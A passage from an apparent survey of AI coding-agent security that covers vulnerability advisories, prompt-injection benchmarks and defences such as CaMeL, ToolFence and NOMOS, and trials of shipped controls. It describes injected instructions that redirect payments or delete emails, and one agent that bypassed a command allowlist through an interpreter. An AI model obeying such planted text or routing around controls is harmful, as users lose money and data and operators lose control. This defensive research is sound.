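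A list of every settings file that some program might act on would never be complete, because developers keep installing new tools. An agent that writes software also has to edit some files that will run later, including build scripts and tests. If a developer runs the tests outside the sandbox, the agent's code runs there too, even if every settings file is protected. It is therefore better to run the project's own code in a sandbox as well, and to have a person review the agent's changes before they reach an unprotected machine.

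### Values that another program reads as instructions

A value in the correct field can still do harm if the program that receives it runs it as instructions. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on a server, lets a request include its own chat template as a formatting option. The template is a small program written in Jinja, a template language with loops. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* explains that a template could loop or call itself excessively, using up the server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding to anyone.

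The advisory describes only this loss of service and does not show that callers could read other customers' data or run arbitrary commands on the server. Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate because an attacker needs authenticated access or the ability to supply a template. An application that forwards its customers' requests unchanged would let every customer supply one. GCVE's *GHSA-6fvq-23cw-5628* lists version 0.11.0 as the first fixed version.

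Removing the `chat_template` field from incoming requests would not have stopped callers from supplying a template. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) notes that they could also place one inside `chat_template_kwargs`, a second field meant for the template's arguments. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025), published about six weeks after the first advisory, vLLM used the second field's contents before properly validating them, so a request could keep the server busy for long periods.

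OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) discusses two ways to repair the second flaw. The first is to hard-code the setting in the server's code so that callers cannot override it. The second is to keep the caller's arguments together and apply them only after checking them against what the template accepts. The report suggests the second may be better. It preserves more of the feature, but its safety depends on the check. Operators whose callers don't need the feature can refuse both fields.

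Anthropic's MCP server for Git provides a clearer example of a bad tool argument. Its tools for comparing versions and switching between them take a *reference*, such as a branch name. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server passed this argument directly to Git without checking that it was a reference, so Git could read some values as options instead. One such option makes Git write its output to a file, so a tool for viewing differences could overwrite files on the machine.

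The repaired server rejects values that begin with a hyphen, then uses Git to check that the value refers to something that exists in the repository. The first check is a small denylist, which works because Git's options have a recognisable form. The second is stronger because it accepts only values with the meaning the tool needs. An argument schema that required only text would have made neither check.

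GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) describes a related flaw in the same server. A tool for creating repositories accepted any path the server's process could reach, and once a repository existed in a folder, the server's other tools could work on that folder too. The developers removed the tool instead of adding a check on the path, because they intended the server only for existing repositories.

### How far advisories can be trusted as evidence

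An advisory is good evidence that a failure was possible in particular versions and that the product's maker thought it needed fixing. It is weaker evidence that the fix worked, as OpenClaw's network setting shows. OpenClaw's advisories explain the faulty assumption, so other developers can look for the same mistake in their own code. This makes them more useful than Microsoft's single sentence about Copilot.

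Several databases may carry the same advisory, but they usually copy the vendor's text, so their entries are not independent confirmation. Counting entries can also overstate the number of flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Openai/Codex package*, for example, lists the flaw in Codex's working directory twice.

Severity scores need just as much care. CVSS, the usual scale, runs from 0 to 10, and the flaw in OpenClaw's network setting has at least five scores:

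| Where the score appears | Score | CVSS version |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, under the GHSA number | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| OSV | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| OSV | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| NVD, from the security company VulnCheck | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| GitLab, under the CVE number | 9.8 | 3.1 |

GitLab's two entries, *GHSA-ww6v-v748-x7g9* (2026) and *CVE-2026-32038* (2026), describe the flaw in the same words and use the same version of the scale, but give different scores. The lower score is based on an attacker making limited changes to data, and the higher one on a complete loss of secrecy, integrity and service. All five scores are based on an attacker who needs no privileges, although OSV describes a setting that only a trusted operator should control. NVD's *CVE-2026-32038* (2026) also shows the score of 9.3 beside a description that mentions trusted operators. An operator deciding how urgently to upgrade should therefore read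 the assumptions behind the score as well as the score.

Advisories cannot show how often harnesses fail. Let F be the number of flaws in a product, d the share that someone finds and reports, and p the share of those for which the maker publishes an advisory. The number of advisories is then

N = F × d × p.

A customer who chooses the product with fewer advisories can end up with the one that has more flaws. For example, a product with 10 flaws has 8 advisories if people find and publish 80% of them, while a product with 40 flaws has 4 if they find and publish 10%.

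The share d depends heavily on who is looking for flaws. Tzanko Matev of Codetracer, who is outside OpenAI, reported the Codex flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025). In its advisories, Anthropic thanks people who reported flaws through HackerOne, a service that passes researchers' findings to companies. Outside researchers examine popular products more, and anyone can inspect OpenClaw's public code. A private harness at a company like the retailer may have the same flaws, but outsiders have little chance of finding them, and the company may see no reason to publish them.

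The share p depends on what the maker regards as a defect. Anthropic published an advisory about its unclear trust question, but it regards running a project's files after the user accepts as intended behaviour. Another company might call the same behaviour a flaw, or might consider even the unclear question too minor for an advisory. Two similar products can therefore have different records.

Advisories also appear some time after flaws are reported. Researchers reported the MCP Git server's flaws in June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2026). The first fix came out that September, judging by its version number, but the advisories date from December. Advisories do not always appear in the order of the fixes. Claude Code's Yarn flaw, fixed in version 1.0.39, became public in November 2025, a month after a flaw fixed in the later version 1.0.111.

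Contests provide some evidence of flaws that are not yet public. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, where researchers win money for demonstrating new vulnerabilities, had a category for coding agents. The *Balkanization* survey explains that an entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, for example through a hostile web page or repository. Merely persuading the model to write something harmful did not count, nor did attacking modes with permission checks turned off. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three targets, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that someone had already reported to the vendor. Yet a June 2026 copy of GitLab's list of advisories for Codex begins with entries from 2025. A short or old list of advisories is therefore not evidence that a product is safe.

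Advisories also don't show how many people a flaw has harmed. MITRE's entries for several of these flaws include an assessment that lists no known exploitation. For CVE-2025-59536, the assessment is from 3 October 2025, the same date that GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives for the advisory, so it doesn't cover later attacks. The assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-50548*, on Cursor's working directory, is from 25 June 2026. An attack on one developer's laptop may also go unreported. To estimate how often a check fails, researchers have to choose a set of calls in advance, run them against a known version, and count both the calls that the check handles correctly and the ones it misses.

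## Experiments on checking tool arguments

Simulated tools let researchers test agents without a wrong payment harming anyone. AgentDojo, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, is a benchmark with simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tools. It pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals and hides the attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. In 2025, a team that again included Debenedetti proposed CaMeL, in which a model writes a program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. In Progent, from the same year, a model writes a policy of permitted tools and arguments for each request, and code checks every call against it. IPIGuard and DRIFT, also from 2025, have the model plan its tool calls in advance. By 2026, several groups were checking individual arguments, often by tracing where a value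 such as a recipient came from.

Three studies from 2026 use AgentDojo to test checks on tool arguments. CapLite and ToolFence, described earlier, compare arguments with the user's request, while *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns an organisation's written policy into rules for tool calls. All three report an *attack success rate*, which here means the share of attacked runs in which AgentDojo's scoring program finds that the attacker achieved the goal. They also report the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without an attack.

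| Design | Who writes the rules | Agent's model | Attack success, without and with the check | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | Fixed code, from the tool schemas | Average of 15 open-weight models | 16.7%, 0% | 59.4%, 28.1% |
| ToolFence | GPT-4.1-mini, from the user's request | Qwen3-max, one of four | 21.2%, 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| NOMOS, banking tasks only | Gemma 4 26B, from a one-page policy | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |

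Each row compares an agent with and without one design, but the rows do not show which design is best because the models and attacks differ. Xu and colleagues use 949 pairs of a task and an attacker's goal, and exclude 20 from the attack success rate because in those the attacker only wants a sentence in the agent's answer. Li and colleagues use a version of AgentDojo with 629 pairs, and average the results over six ways of wording the attack.

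### Who writes the rules

A model can write rules to fit the user's request, but the rules may be bad. Xu and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, each of which wrote the rules for its own defences. Without a defence, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. With the Progent defence, 676 still succeeded, spread over 14 of the 15 models, and the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. The rules were therefore too loose in some places and too strict in others.

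CaMeL let only 20 attacks through, but with one model its programs failed to run in 68% of cases. A mistake the model makes in a CaMeL program usually stops the task, whereas a mistake it makes in the other design's policy can permit a bad tool call.

Larger models did not write safer policies. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because larger models followed injected instructions more often. But all of these models are small by current standards. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers reported that policies written by a model cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that hand-written policies cut it to zero. Results for CaMeL vary just as much. Its developers reported that task completion fell from 84% to 77% in their main configuration, whereas in Xu and colleagues' tests average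 completion fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. The tests on small models are a good reason not to let a small local model write its own permissions, but they are weak evidence about frontier models.

CapLite's rules come from fixed code, and the model only fills in a plan. A planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and fixes the list of calls before the agent reads any results. The planner can leave gaps for values that the agent has to look up. The agent then reads what it needs, and a later step fills each gap with a value that code has extracted. Before each write, code checks that every authority field holds a value from the request. An injection can change what the agent looks up, but it cannot add a write to the list.

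In NOMOS, a model reads the organisation's policy before deployment and turns its sentences into rules. Each rule names some tools and a condition from a fixed vocabulary. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produce. While the agent works, code applies the rules using facts from tool results and the user's messages, so it does not rely on the agent's statement that the user has approved a payment.

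NOMOS checks the rules that a model extracts from a policy by comparing each one with the tool schemas, without a prover or another model. Yu and colleagues found that many of the extracted rules could not work. For example, the policy for a shop's support agent requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that the agent uses to authenticate people, so the agent could never have used any tool. NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for the shop. When the researchers turned off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

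Other defects make a rule too weak instead of too strict. The model attached a rule about unknown recipients to an email tool, but the rule read an argument called `recipient` instead of the tool's actual argument, `recipients`, so it never refused anything. NOMOS can catch this mistake because the names differ, but it cannot check whether a working rule means the same as the sentence it came from. For example, one airline rule blocked every change to a basic-economy booking, although the policy allows these customers to upgrade their cabin.

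### Two payments through ToolFence's checker

In an example from Li and colleagues, a check can distinguish between two calls to the same permitted tool. A user has authorised one payment of $100 to BillPay, and a tool result contains text meant to redirect the payment to Mallory. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model turns the user's request into a *capability*, a record of what the agent may do. This capability permits a single call to `send_money`, with BillPay as the recipient and 100 as the amount.

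The agent then proposes a call c. ToolFence's monitor, which is ordinary code, permits it only if four conditions hold:

permit(c) = stage ∧ tool ∧ arguments ∧ (uses left > 0),

where ∧ means "and".

| Condition | `send_money(BillPay, 100)` | `send_money(Mallory, 100)` |
|---|---|---|
| The task has reached the payment stage | Yes | Yes |
| The capability covers this tool and its effect | Yes | Yes |
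| The recipient and amount match the capability | Yes | No |
| A use is left | Yes | Yes |
| Result | The payment runs | The monitor refuses the call |

For the first call, the monitor reserves the single use in the same step as the check, so two simultaneous calls cannot both claim it. Once the payment service confirms the payment, the use is gone. If the service returns no clear result, the use stays reserved until someone establishes what happened. The agent therefore cannot pay twice by retrying.

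The second call fails before the monitor reserves anything, so the agent can still pay BillPay. ToolFence stores the name Mallory along with everything else the tools returned. A stored result can supply a value if a capability specifies that result as the source, but it can never create a capability.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of ToolFence's argument check by removing it. They used Llama 3.3 70B and Agent Security Bench, which plants instructions in tool results and in the agent's long-term memory. Attacks succeeded in 45.4% of cases without ToolFence and in 5.1% with it. When the researchers kept the rest of ToolFence but stopped comparing argument values, attacks succeeded in 24.0% of cases. This change raised the agent's task completion rate by only 0.7 percentage points. For these attacks, a list of permitted tools would therefore have been a poor substitute for checking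 arguments.

### When the right value appears only in untrusted data

In the BillPay example, the user's authority already fixes the recipient, but many real requests do not name one. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`, and the account number appears only in that file. In the attacked version, the file also contains an instruction to send money to a different account first.

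Yu and colleagues describe how NOMOS handles this task. The policy allows payments only to people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. When the agent followed the injected message and tried to pay the attacker, NOMOS blocked the payment because the attacker's account met neither condition. The genuine payee's account didn't meet them either, so NOMOS also blocked the legitimate payment when there was no attack.

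By contrast, 16 attacks succeeded when Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks with the same model. Twelve of these came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't give the account number. Progent derives its policy from the user's request, so in these two tasks the policy couldn't require a particular account number.

CapLite handles such a case by asking the user to confirm the value. Xu and colleagues count the task as failed whenever CapLite asks, because nobody answers questions in their tests, so CapLite looks worse than it would with a user present. In one Slack task, CapLite finished after one question when a simulated user gave the right answer. But the user has to know the right answer, and someone who has never seen the payee's account number may approve whatever the agent found.

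ToolFence can take the value from the source the user named, and its reviewing model's instructions include this bill as an example of a payment to allow. But it cannot by itself distinguish between two account numbers in the same file or detect a forged bill. Li and colleagues report no successful attack on AgentDojo, so this weakness did not show in their results. An operator should still use such a rule only for sources that strangers cannot write to.

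Xu and colleagues considered and rejected a similar shortcut, in which CapLite would accept a record's identifier if the record's name matched a phrase in the request. A matching name does not show who created the record. When they planted records with matching names under this rule, the agent acted on the planted record in 23 of 103 attempts. The shortcut changed the number of completed tasks very little, lowering it on some models and raising it on others.

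### Permitted values in calls that nobody requested

A call can pass an argument check even though the user never asked for the action. CapLite's list of committed writes is meant to block such calls. Xu and colleagues tested the list on eight models by letting the planner add writes after it had read tool results. The argument check stayed on, but 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded because the attackers' goals used values that also appeared in the user's request. When they kept the list and removed the argument check, 106 attacks succeeded, and none succeeded with both in place.

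NOMOS has no such list. Its banking rules treat a payment as requested if the user has named the recipient or dealt with them before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected instruction and sent money, nearly always to a friend of the user who appeared in the transaction history. When Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the same rules, it made such payments more often, in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. A rule that tied each payment to a user request for that payment would block these transfers, but Yu and colleagues have not tested one.

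AgentDojo counted none of these runs as successful attacks, because the money did not reach the attacker. The attack success rate in the table is therefore zero, even though the user lost money on payments that the attacker's text had caused. In eight runs of office tasks, the agent deleted a total of 37 of the user's emails on the attacker's orders. The scoring program also counted these attacks as failed, because NOMOS had blocked the message that would have sent data out.

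AgentDojo's score can also overstate how many attacks succeed. On the Slack tasks, it counted 10.5% of attacks on Llama as successful despite NOMOS. NOMOS had refused every malicious call in all eleven of these runs, but for the attack goal in these runs, the score is based on the calls an agent attempts rather than their effects. Yu and colleagues therefore give a second rate that counts an attack as successful only if a malicious call ran. This is a better measure of the check, though it still leaves out the payments to friends and the deleted emails.

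### Attackers who know the design

Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks specifically against CapLite, since attacks written before a defence existed cannot exploit its particular weaknesses. The first told the agent to fetch a web address chosen by the attacker, which could carry stolen text out through a tool that only reads. It succeeded in 85 of 168 runs without a defence and in none with CapLite, because CapLite treats web addresses as authority fields even in reading tools. The second attack, the planted record with a matching name, succeeded in 49 of 104 undefended runs and in none with CapLite's normal rules.

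Yu and colleagues added false claims to the injected text, for example that the account holder had approved the payment and that the payee was already known. With NOMOS, no payment reached the attacker in 144 runs, though the agent paid a known payee in seven. This is limited evidence for NOMOS, because the false claims made the attack less persuasive to the model. Without NOMOS, it succeeded in 34.7% of runs, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary attack. NOMOS is also designed not to accept claims in free text as facts.

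Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the user an unexpected payment and so appear in the transaction history as a known counterparty. The rule would then permit payments to the attacker. AgentDojo cannot test this because its attackers can edit text in existing records but cannot create new ones. An operator could reduce the risk by counting only people the user has paid before as known counterparties.

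ToolFence's hardest test was AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several search results, emails and calendar entries. Each piece makes the next step look like an ordinary part of the task. Without a defence, 76% to 82% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Li and colleagues report that ToolFence reduced the success rate to 20.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, 29.4% for Qwen3-max and 38.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. They explain that the reviewing model sometimes approved overly broad permissions because the malicious step seemed necessary.

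The attack success rate against the same system was therefore zero on one benchmark and up to 38% on another. The attackers had refined their text against a different model and had not even adapted it to ToolFence. None of these experiments let an attacker see which calls the checker had refused and try again, whereas the attacking model in Mellafe Zuvic's small test could do so.

### How much legitimate work is lost

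CapLite's agents completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as undefended ones, but refusals explain only a small part of this. Xu and colleagues classified 1,046 failed runs by their main cause. The cause was a plan with wrong or missing writes in 43% of the runs, and CapLite stopping to ask for confirmation in only 8%. On eight models, turning off the argument check raised the completion rate from 25.6% to 31.2%, whereas undefended agents reached 47.2%. Letting the planner add writes after reading tool results raised the rate only to 27.7%. The researchers attribute most of the loss to the small models' poor planning. CapLite's plans also cannot repeat a step for every item in a list, or choose between two actions depending on what the agent finds.

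A stronger model would not necessarily reduce the drop in task completion that CapLite causes. The largest model in the study completed 90.7% of tasks without a defense and 42.3% with CapLite, a larger drop than the average across models. CapLite seems best suited to short requests in which the user states every important value.

ToolFence lost between 1.0 and 4.3 percentage points on Qwen3-max and Llama 3.3 70B across the four benchmarks. Its reviewing model can add a permission that the original rules left out. Li and colleagues found that removing the reviewer on Agent Security Bench cut the share of tasks that Llama completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which is lower than with no defence. Attack success hardly changed. The reviewer seems clearly useful on that benchmark, but AgentLAB's attackers managed to mislead it, which is another reason to have a person decide about payments.

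NOMOS shows how much the loss depends on the kind of work. Yu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 26B on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks:

| Tasks | Attack success, without and with NOMOS | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

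The losses on banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, with so few tasks. On Slack, NOMOS prevented most of the useful work. A typical Slack request is to summarise an article that a colleague posted, and the agent finds the link by reading the channel. An attacker's link arrives the same way, so a rule that accepts only links named by the user blocks both.

An earlier version of the Slack rules allowed 57.1% of the ordinary tasks, and 14.3% of attacks succeeded. It had the kind of defect described above, in which a rule checks an argument that the tool does not have. Correcting the defect stopped the attacks, but it also blocked most of the ordinary tasks that the earlier version had allowed. Some of those tasks had worked only because the defective rule had no effect.

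Enforcing a policy can help when the policy is part of the task. τ²-bench simulates customer service and supplies its own written policies. Gemma 4 26B completed 39.2% of the airline tasks without NOMOS and 47.6% with it, though a difference of this size could be chance. The share it completed without breaking any rule the researchers measured rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, which is unlikely to be chance. When NOMOS blocks a forbidden cancellation, the agent can still find a permitted way to finish the task. If the cancellation goes through, it leaves errors in the records that the benchmark uses for scoring.

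The time these checks take is a smaller problem. In a sample of AgentDojo tasks, Li and colleagues measured an average of 6.3 seconds per task without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL.

### What a zero can show

An agent that does nothing will never carry out an attack, so a study needs to report how often the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted. In Xu and colleagues' tests with DRIFT, no attacks succeeded on four of the models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, the agent made a call with the attacker's account number or password in 183 of 432 attacked runs, and NOMOS blocked it every time. The other 249 runs are weaker evidence about the checker because the agent never made the call the attacker wanted.

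A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by replacing the model with a simulated one that always obeys the attacker. Tiffany and colleagues make a similar assumption when they evaluate Sapien. Li and colleagues ran a similar test by giving ToolFence's rules 285 unauthorised calls, some recorded from an agent and some constructed. Rules that checked only the tool admitted 89% of them. Adding checks on the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to five calls, all from one task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number. How much each check contributed depends on the mix of violations the researchers chose, so the test does not show which check matters most in practice.

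The source of the policy limits what a zero can mean. Benchmarks usually include a list of the correct calls for each task, and a researcher could turn that list into a policy that permits nothing else. Let A be the permitted calls and U the unsafe ones. If the correct calls are all safe, then

A ∩ U = ∅,

and a working checker will never let an unsafe call through. Zero unsafe actions then shows that the checker enforces its policy. It does not show that the checker can discover which actions are unsafe, because the answer key has already settled that. An operator has no answer key for a new request, and writing a policy without one is the harder problem.

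The three studies instead build their policies from tool schemas, users' requests and written policies. Yu and colleagues come closest to the problem on AgentDojo, which has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each group of tasks. They acknowledge that several sentences name what the attackers target, and they revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. Their results on τ²-bench do not have this weakness, because the benchmark's developers wrote the policies there.

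Xu and colleagues checked the logs of 25,452 CapLite runs and found no violation. Working outside the running agent, they derived the rules again from each request and tool list, then checked that every write was on the committed list and that every authority field held a value the user had stated or confirmed. This is good evidence that the code does what its designers intended, but the audit covers only those two rules. A run would still pass if an injection changed the date of a hotel booking, because CapLite does not treat dates as authority fields.

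Measuring violations with a separate set of rules is better, although those rules can also miss some violations. Yu and colleagues wrote such a set by hand for τ²-bench. On the airline tasks, 66.3% of the calls that changed data broke at least one rule without NOMOS, compared with 2.6% with it. On the shop tasks, the rates were initially 27.7% and 3.3%. They then reviewed a sample of 160 calls and found that their measuring rules had missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. After they added two rules, the rates for the same recorded runs rose to 30.8% and 6.9%.

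## Security controls measured in shipped coding agents

CapLite, ToolFence and NOMOS are research designs, but most developers rely on the controls that come with their coding agent. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* examines those controls through a survey of 40 products and an experiment on six of them.

### What the products offer

The survey covered ten features: automatic approval, network isolation, command allowlists, command denylists, MCP permissions, filters for prompt injection, path restrictions, read-only modes, audit logs and project trust. Three language models and two researchers rated every feature in every product, for a total of 400 combinations. They used official documentation, command-line help and, when available, source code. Three matching votes settled a rating, so the models could outvote the researchers.

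The raters confirmed that a feature was present in 205 cases and absent in 83. They could not resolve the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed features, 109 are opt-in (users have to turn them on). Of these 109 ratings, 26 are for automatic approval, which removes a protection. Excluding automatic approval, 83 of the 175 confirmed protections are opt-in, and slightly more than half are on by default. Read-only mode is opt-in in 30 of the 31 products known to have it, which is reasonable because an agent that can't write files can't do most programming work.

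The raters could not resolve 53.1% of ratings for closed-source products, compared with 15.9% for open-source products. They were told not to assume a control was absent just because the documentation didn't mention it, so an unresolved rating doesn't mean the control is missing. But a company choosing a closed-source product often can't tell from public material whether a control exists or is on by default, and has to ask the vendor.

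Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that their security controls varied widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, limits only the agent's cost and number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox for three platforms. Such comparisons date quickly. When Barbaste and colleagues re-examined eight of the harnesses three months after the first study, they had to revise three of their general observations substantially. The survey of 40 products describes them as of 31 August 2026.

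### How the trials worked

The experiment covered Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme. The researchers chose products whose code they could inspect and that had at most one feature rated absent or unresolved, so these six probably have more of the features than most coding agents.

The researchers wrote or adapted 23 programming tasks and planted misleading material in the project files, tools or outside services. The material presented a harmful action as a normal part of the work. In one task, the user asks for a repair to a job scheduler, and the maintenance notes wrongly describe deleting the queue as a necessary step. Each task tested one control. The researchers ran each task ten times in each harness with the control off and ten times with it on, where the product allowed both. They left out audit logs, which record actions without preventing them. All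 2,500 trials used the model GLM-5.2, and each ran in a new container.

After each trial, code outside the container checked for specific harmful effects, such as a deleted file or a secret that had reached the attacker's server. The *attack success rate* here is

attack-effect checks passed ÷ attack-effect checks with a verdict,

where passing a check means that the harm occurred. Utility is the same fraction for checks on the work the user requested. One trial can include several checks. The scheduler task has five for attack effects and nine for utility, so an attack can succeed in part. These rates therefore aren't comparable with AgentDojo's, which count whole runs.

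| Control | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off and on | Utility, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2%, 95.6% | 77.1%, 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1%, 0.8% | 90.9%, 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1%, 50.0% | 99.2%, 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7%, 1.3% | 94.6%, 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2%, 54.2% | 73.3%, 73.9% |
| Injection filter | 1 | 26.7%, 23.3% | 85.0%, 83.1% |
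| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0%, 46.9% | 81.6%, 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3%, 0.8% | 69.8%, 35.8% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3%, 40.3% | 100%, 80.0% |

Each control was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the table does not rank them. Read-only mode, for instance, had little to prevent, since only 8.3% of the attack checks passed without it. The injection filter's small effect could easily be due to chance. The filter looks for explicit signs of injected instructions, and the planted material mostly resembled ordinary project notes.

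### Automatic approval

Automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, raised attack success in all six harnesses. When it was off, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, decided the permission requests in place of a person. The 29.2% figure therefore depends on that model's judgement as well as on the harnesses.

With the reviewer, 81.7% of attack checks passed in Codex, but only 3.3% passed in Gemini CLI and none in Qwen Code. The same model reviewed requests from all three, so the difference probably comes partly from which actions each harness refers for approval. The reviewer also blocked useful work in some products. It lowered utility from 94.6% to 50.0% in Qwen Code, but by only 2.3 percentage points in Gemini CLI.

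The trials are weak evidence about how well human approval works, because a person might do better or worse than this reviewer. They are much better evidence against removing approval when nothing else limits the agent.

### When the control blocks the task

Network isolation stopped nearly all the attacks it was tested against but cut utility by 24.5 percentage points. The agents passed 162 fewer utility checks with isolation on, and 161 of those checks required a network connection. The agents did local programming work as well as before.

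In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Claude Code's network policy blocked the registry, so neither the installation nor the leak happened. A rule that allowed only the registry might have let the installation run and still stopped the leak, if the attacker's server was at a different address.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, found the same drawback in a smaller study with one local model. They observed no harm from attacks in a sandbox without network access, but agents completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. All 14 failed runs required the agent to upload something.

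Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests for the agent. The uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to an upload, because the program approved the destination without checking the contents. Cowork's network rules had the same weakness. Checking uploads for complete lines from the secret file let all the legitimate ones through but missed a secret that no longer matched a complete line. In a follow-up test, requiring the upload to match an agreed text exactly stopped both attacks but also rejected uploads with harmless formatting differences. A version that ignored those differences accepted both legitimate uploads and rejected both attacks, but it had only four runs, too few to show how reliable it is.

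Read-only mode also reduced utility mainly on tasks that needed the ability it blocked. The tests covered an ordering system that the agent had to change and an audit of bicycle dispatch records. Of the 367 utility checks lost, 347 came from the ordering system, a difference not visible in the average loss of 34 percentage points. An operator could reasonably use read-only mode for audits and turn it off for repairs.

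### One label, different protection

Path restrictions are meant to keep an agent from changing files outside permitted folders. Products with this control gave very different results:

| Harness | Attack success, restriction off | Attack success, restriction on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0% |
| gptme | 90.0% | 0% |
| Qwen Code | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini CLI | Not tested | 95.0% |
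| GitHub Copilot | Not tested | 90.0% |

The overall rate of 46.9% is not representative of any one harness, because it averages two that blocked every attack and two that blocked almost none. Codex enforces its path restriction in the sandbox, which also confines programs that the agent starts. The attacks in these tasks worked through helper programs, which a rule covering only the harness's own file tools would miss. This may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test it. The figure for Claude Code applies only to the setting tested. The results from Codex and gptme show that a path restriction can stop these attacks with little effect on utility, so an operator should test whether a product's restriction covers programs as well as file tools.

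The average for MCP permissions combines two kinds of attack. In two tasks, the attacker needed a privileged tool that the agent was not supposed to use, and turning the permissions on cut the number of attack checks passed from 100 to 10 out of 120. In the third task, false business records led the agent to misuse database tools that it was allowed to call, and the number fell only from 196 to 185 out of 240. As in the ToolFence experiments, a list of permitted tools did not remove the need to check what the calls contained.

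The average for project trust, the control behind several of the project-file vulnerabilities described earlier, is also misleading, because Gemini CLI refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted. It completed no work and allowed no attack in all 40 of those trials, which lowered the overall rates of both utility and attack success. In the other agents, project trust reduced attack success from 75.8% to 50.4%, and utility stayed at 100%.

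The corrected average still combines tasks with very different results. In two tasks, marking the project as untrusted reduced the attack checks passed from 62 to 3 out of 120. In the other two, the number barely changed, from 120 to 118 out of 120. In one of these, the harmful request was in the project's own instructions, and the attack succeeded in every trial whether or not the project was trusted. Marking a project as untrusted can stop a harness from loading its tools and configuration, but the agent may still read the project's text while it works.

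### Lists of commands

Denylists did better than allowlists in these trials, but this is weak evidence against allowlists because the denylist result comes almost entirely from one of the two tasks. In that task, denylists cut attack success from 83.3% to 2.5% across four harnesses. In the other, no attack succeeded in any harness, even with the denylist off. The planted text was also fixed in advance, and, unlike in ShellSieve, nobody searched for commands that the lists missed.

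Denylists also slightly improved utility, because some attacks spoiled the user's work. In Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, for example, blocking an attack kept signing-key material out of a report the user had requested.

Allowlists left attack success at 50.0% overall, from 18.3% in Qwen Code to 95.0% in gptme. In one trial, the allowlist blocked a program, but the agent ran it through an interpreter on the list. An allowlist is therefore only as strict as the most powerful program on it. If that program is an interpreter, the sandbox has to limit what the agent can do, as it does for a shell tool. Removing interpreters from the list would help where the agent doesn't need them, but most coding agents have to run the code they write.

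*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which presents a research prototype, provides further evidence of this weakness. Checks on the names of paths, programs and hosts stopped only 8 of the paper's 74 attacks. The prototype's own checking program stopped or referred for review all but two of the attacks that passed through it. But without a sandbox around the agent, it stopped none of the 10 attacks that bypassed it.

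Allowlists more than doubled the agents' token use, which the utility score does not measure. Agents used about 79 million input tokens (the units of text a model reads) with allowlists on, compared with 35 million with them off. Claude Code accounted for two thirds of the increase. Agents may have used the extra tokens looking for other ways to do what the allowlist had blocked. An operator considering allowlists should compare running costs as well as completed work.

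### How widely the results apply

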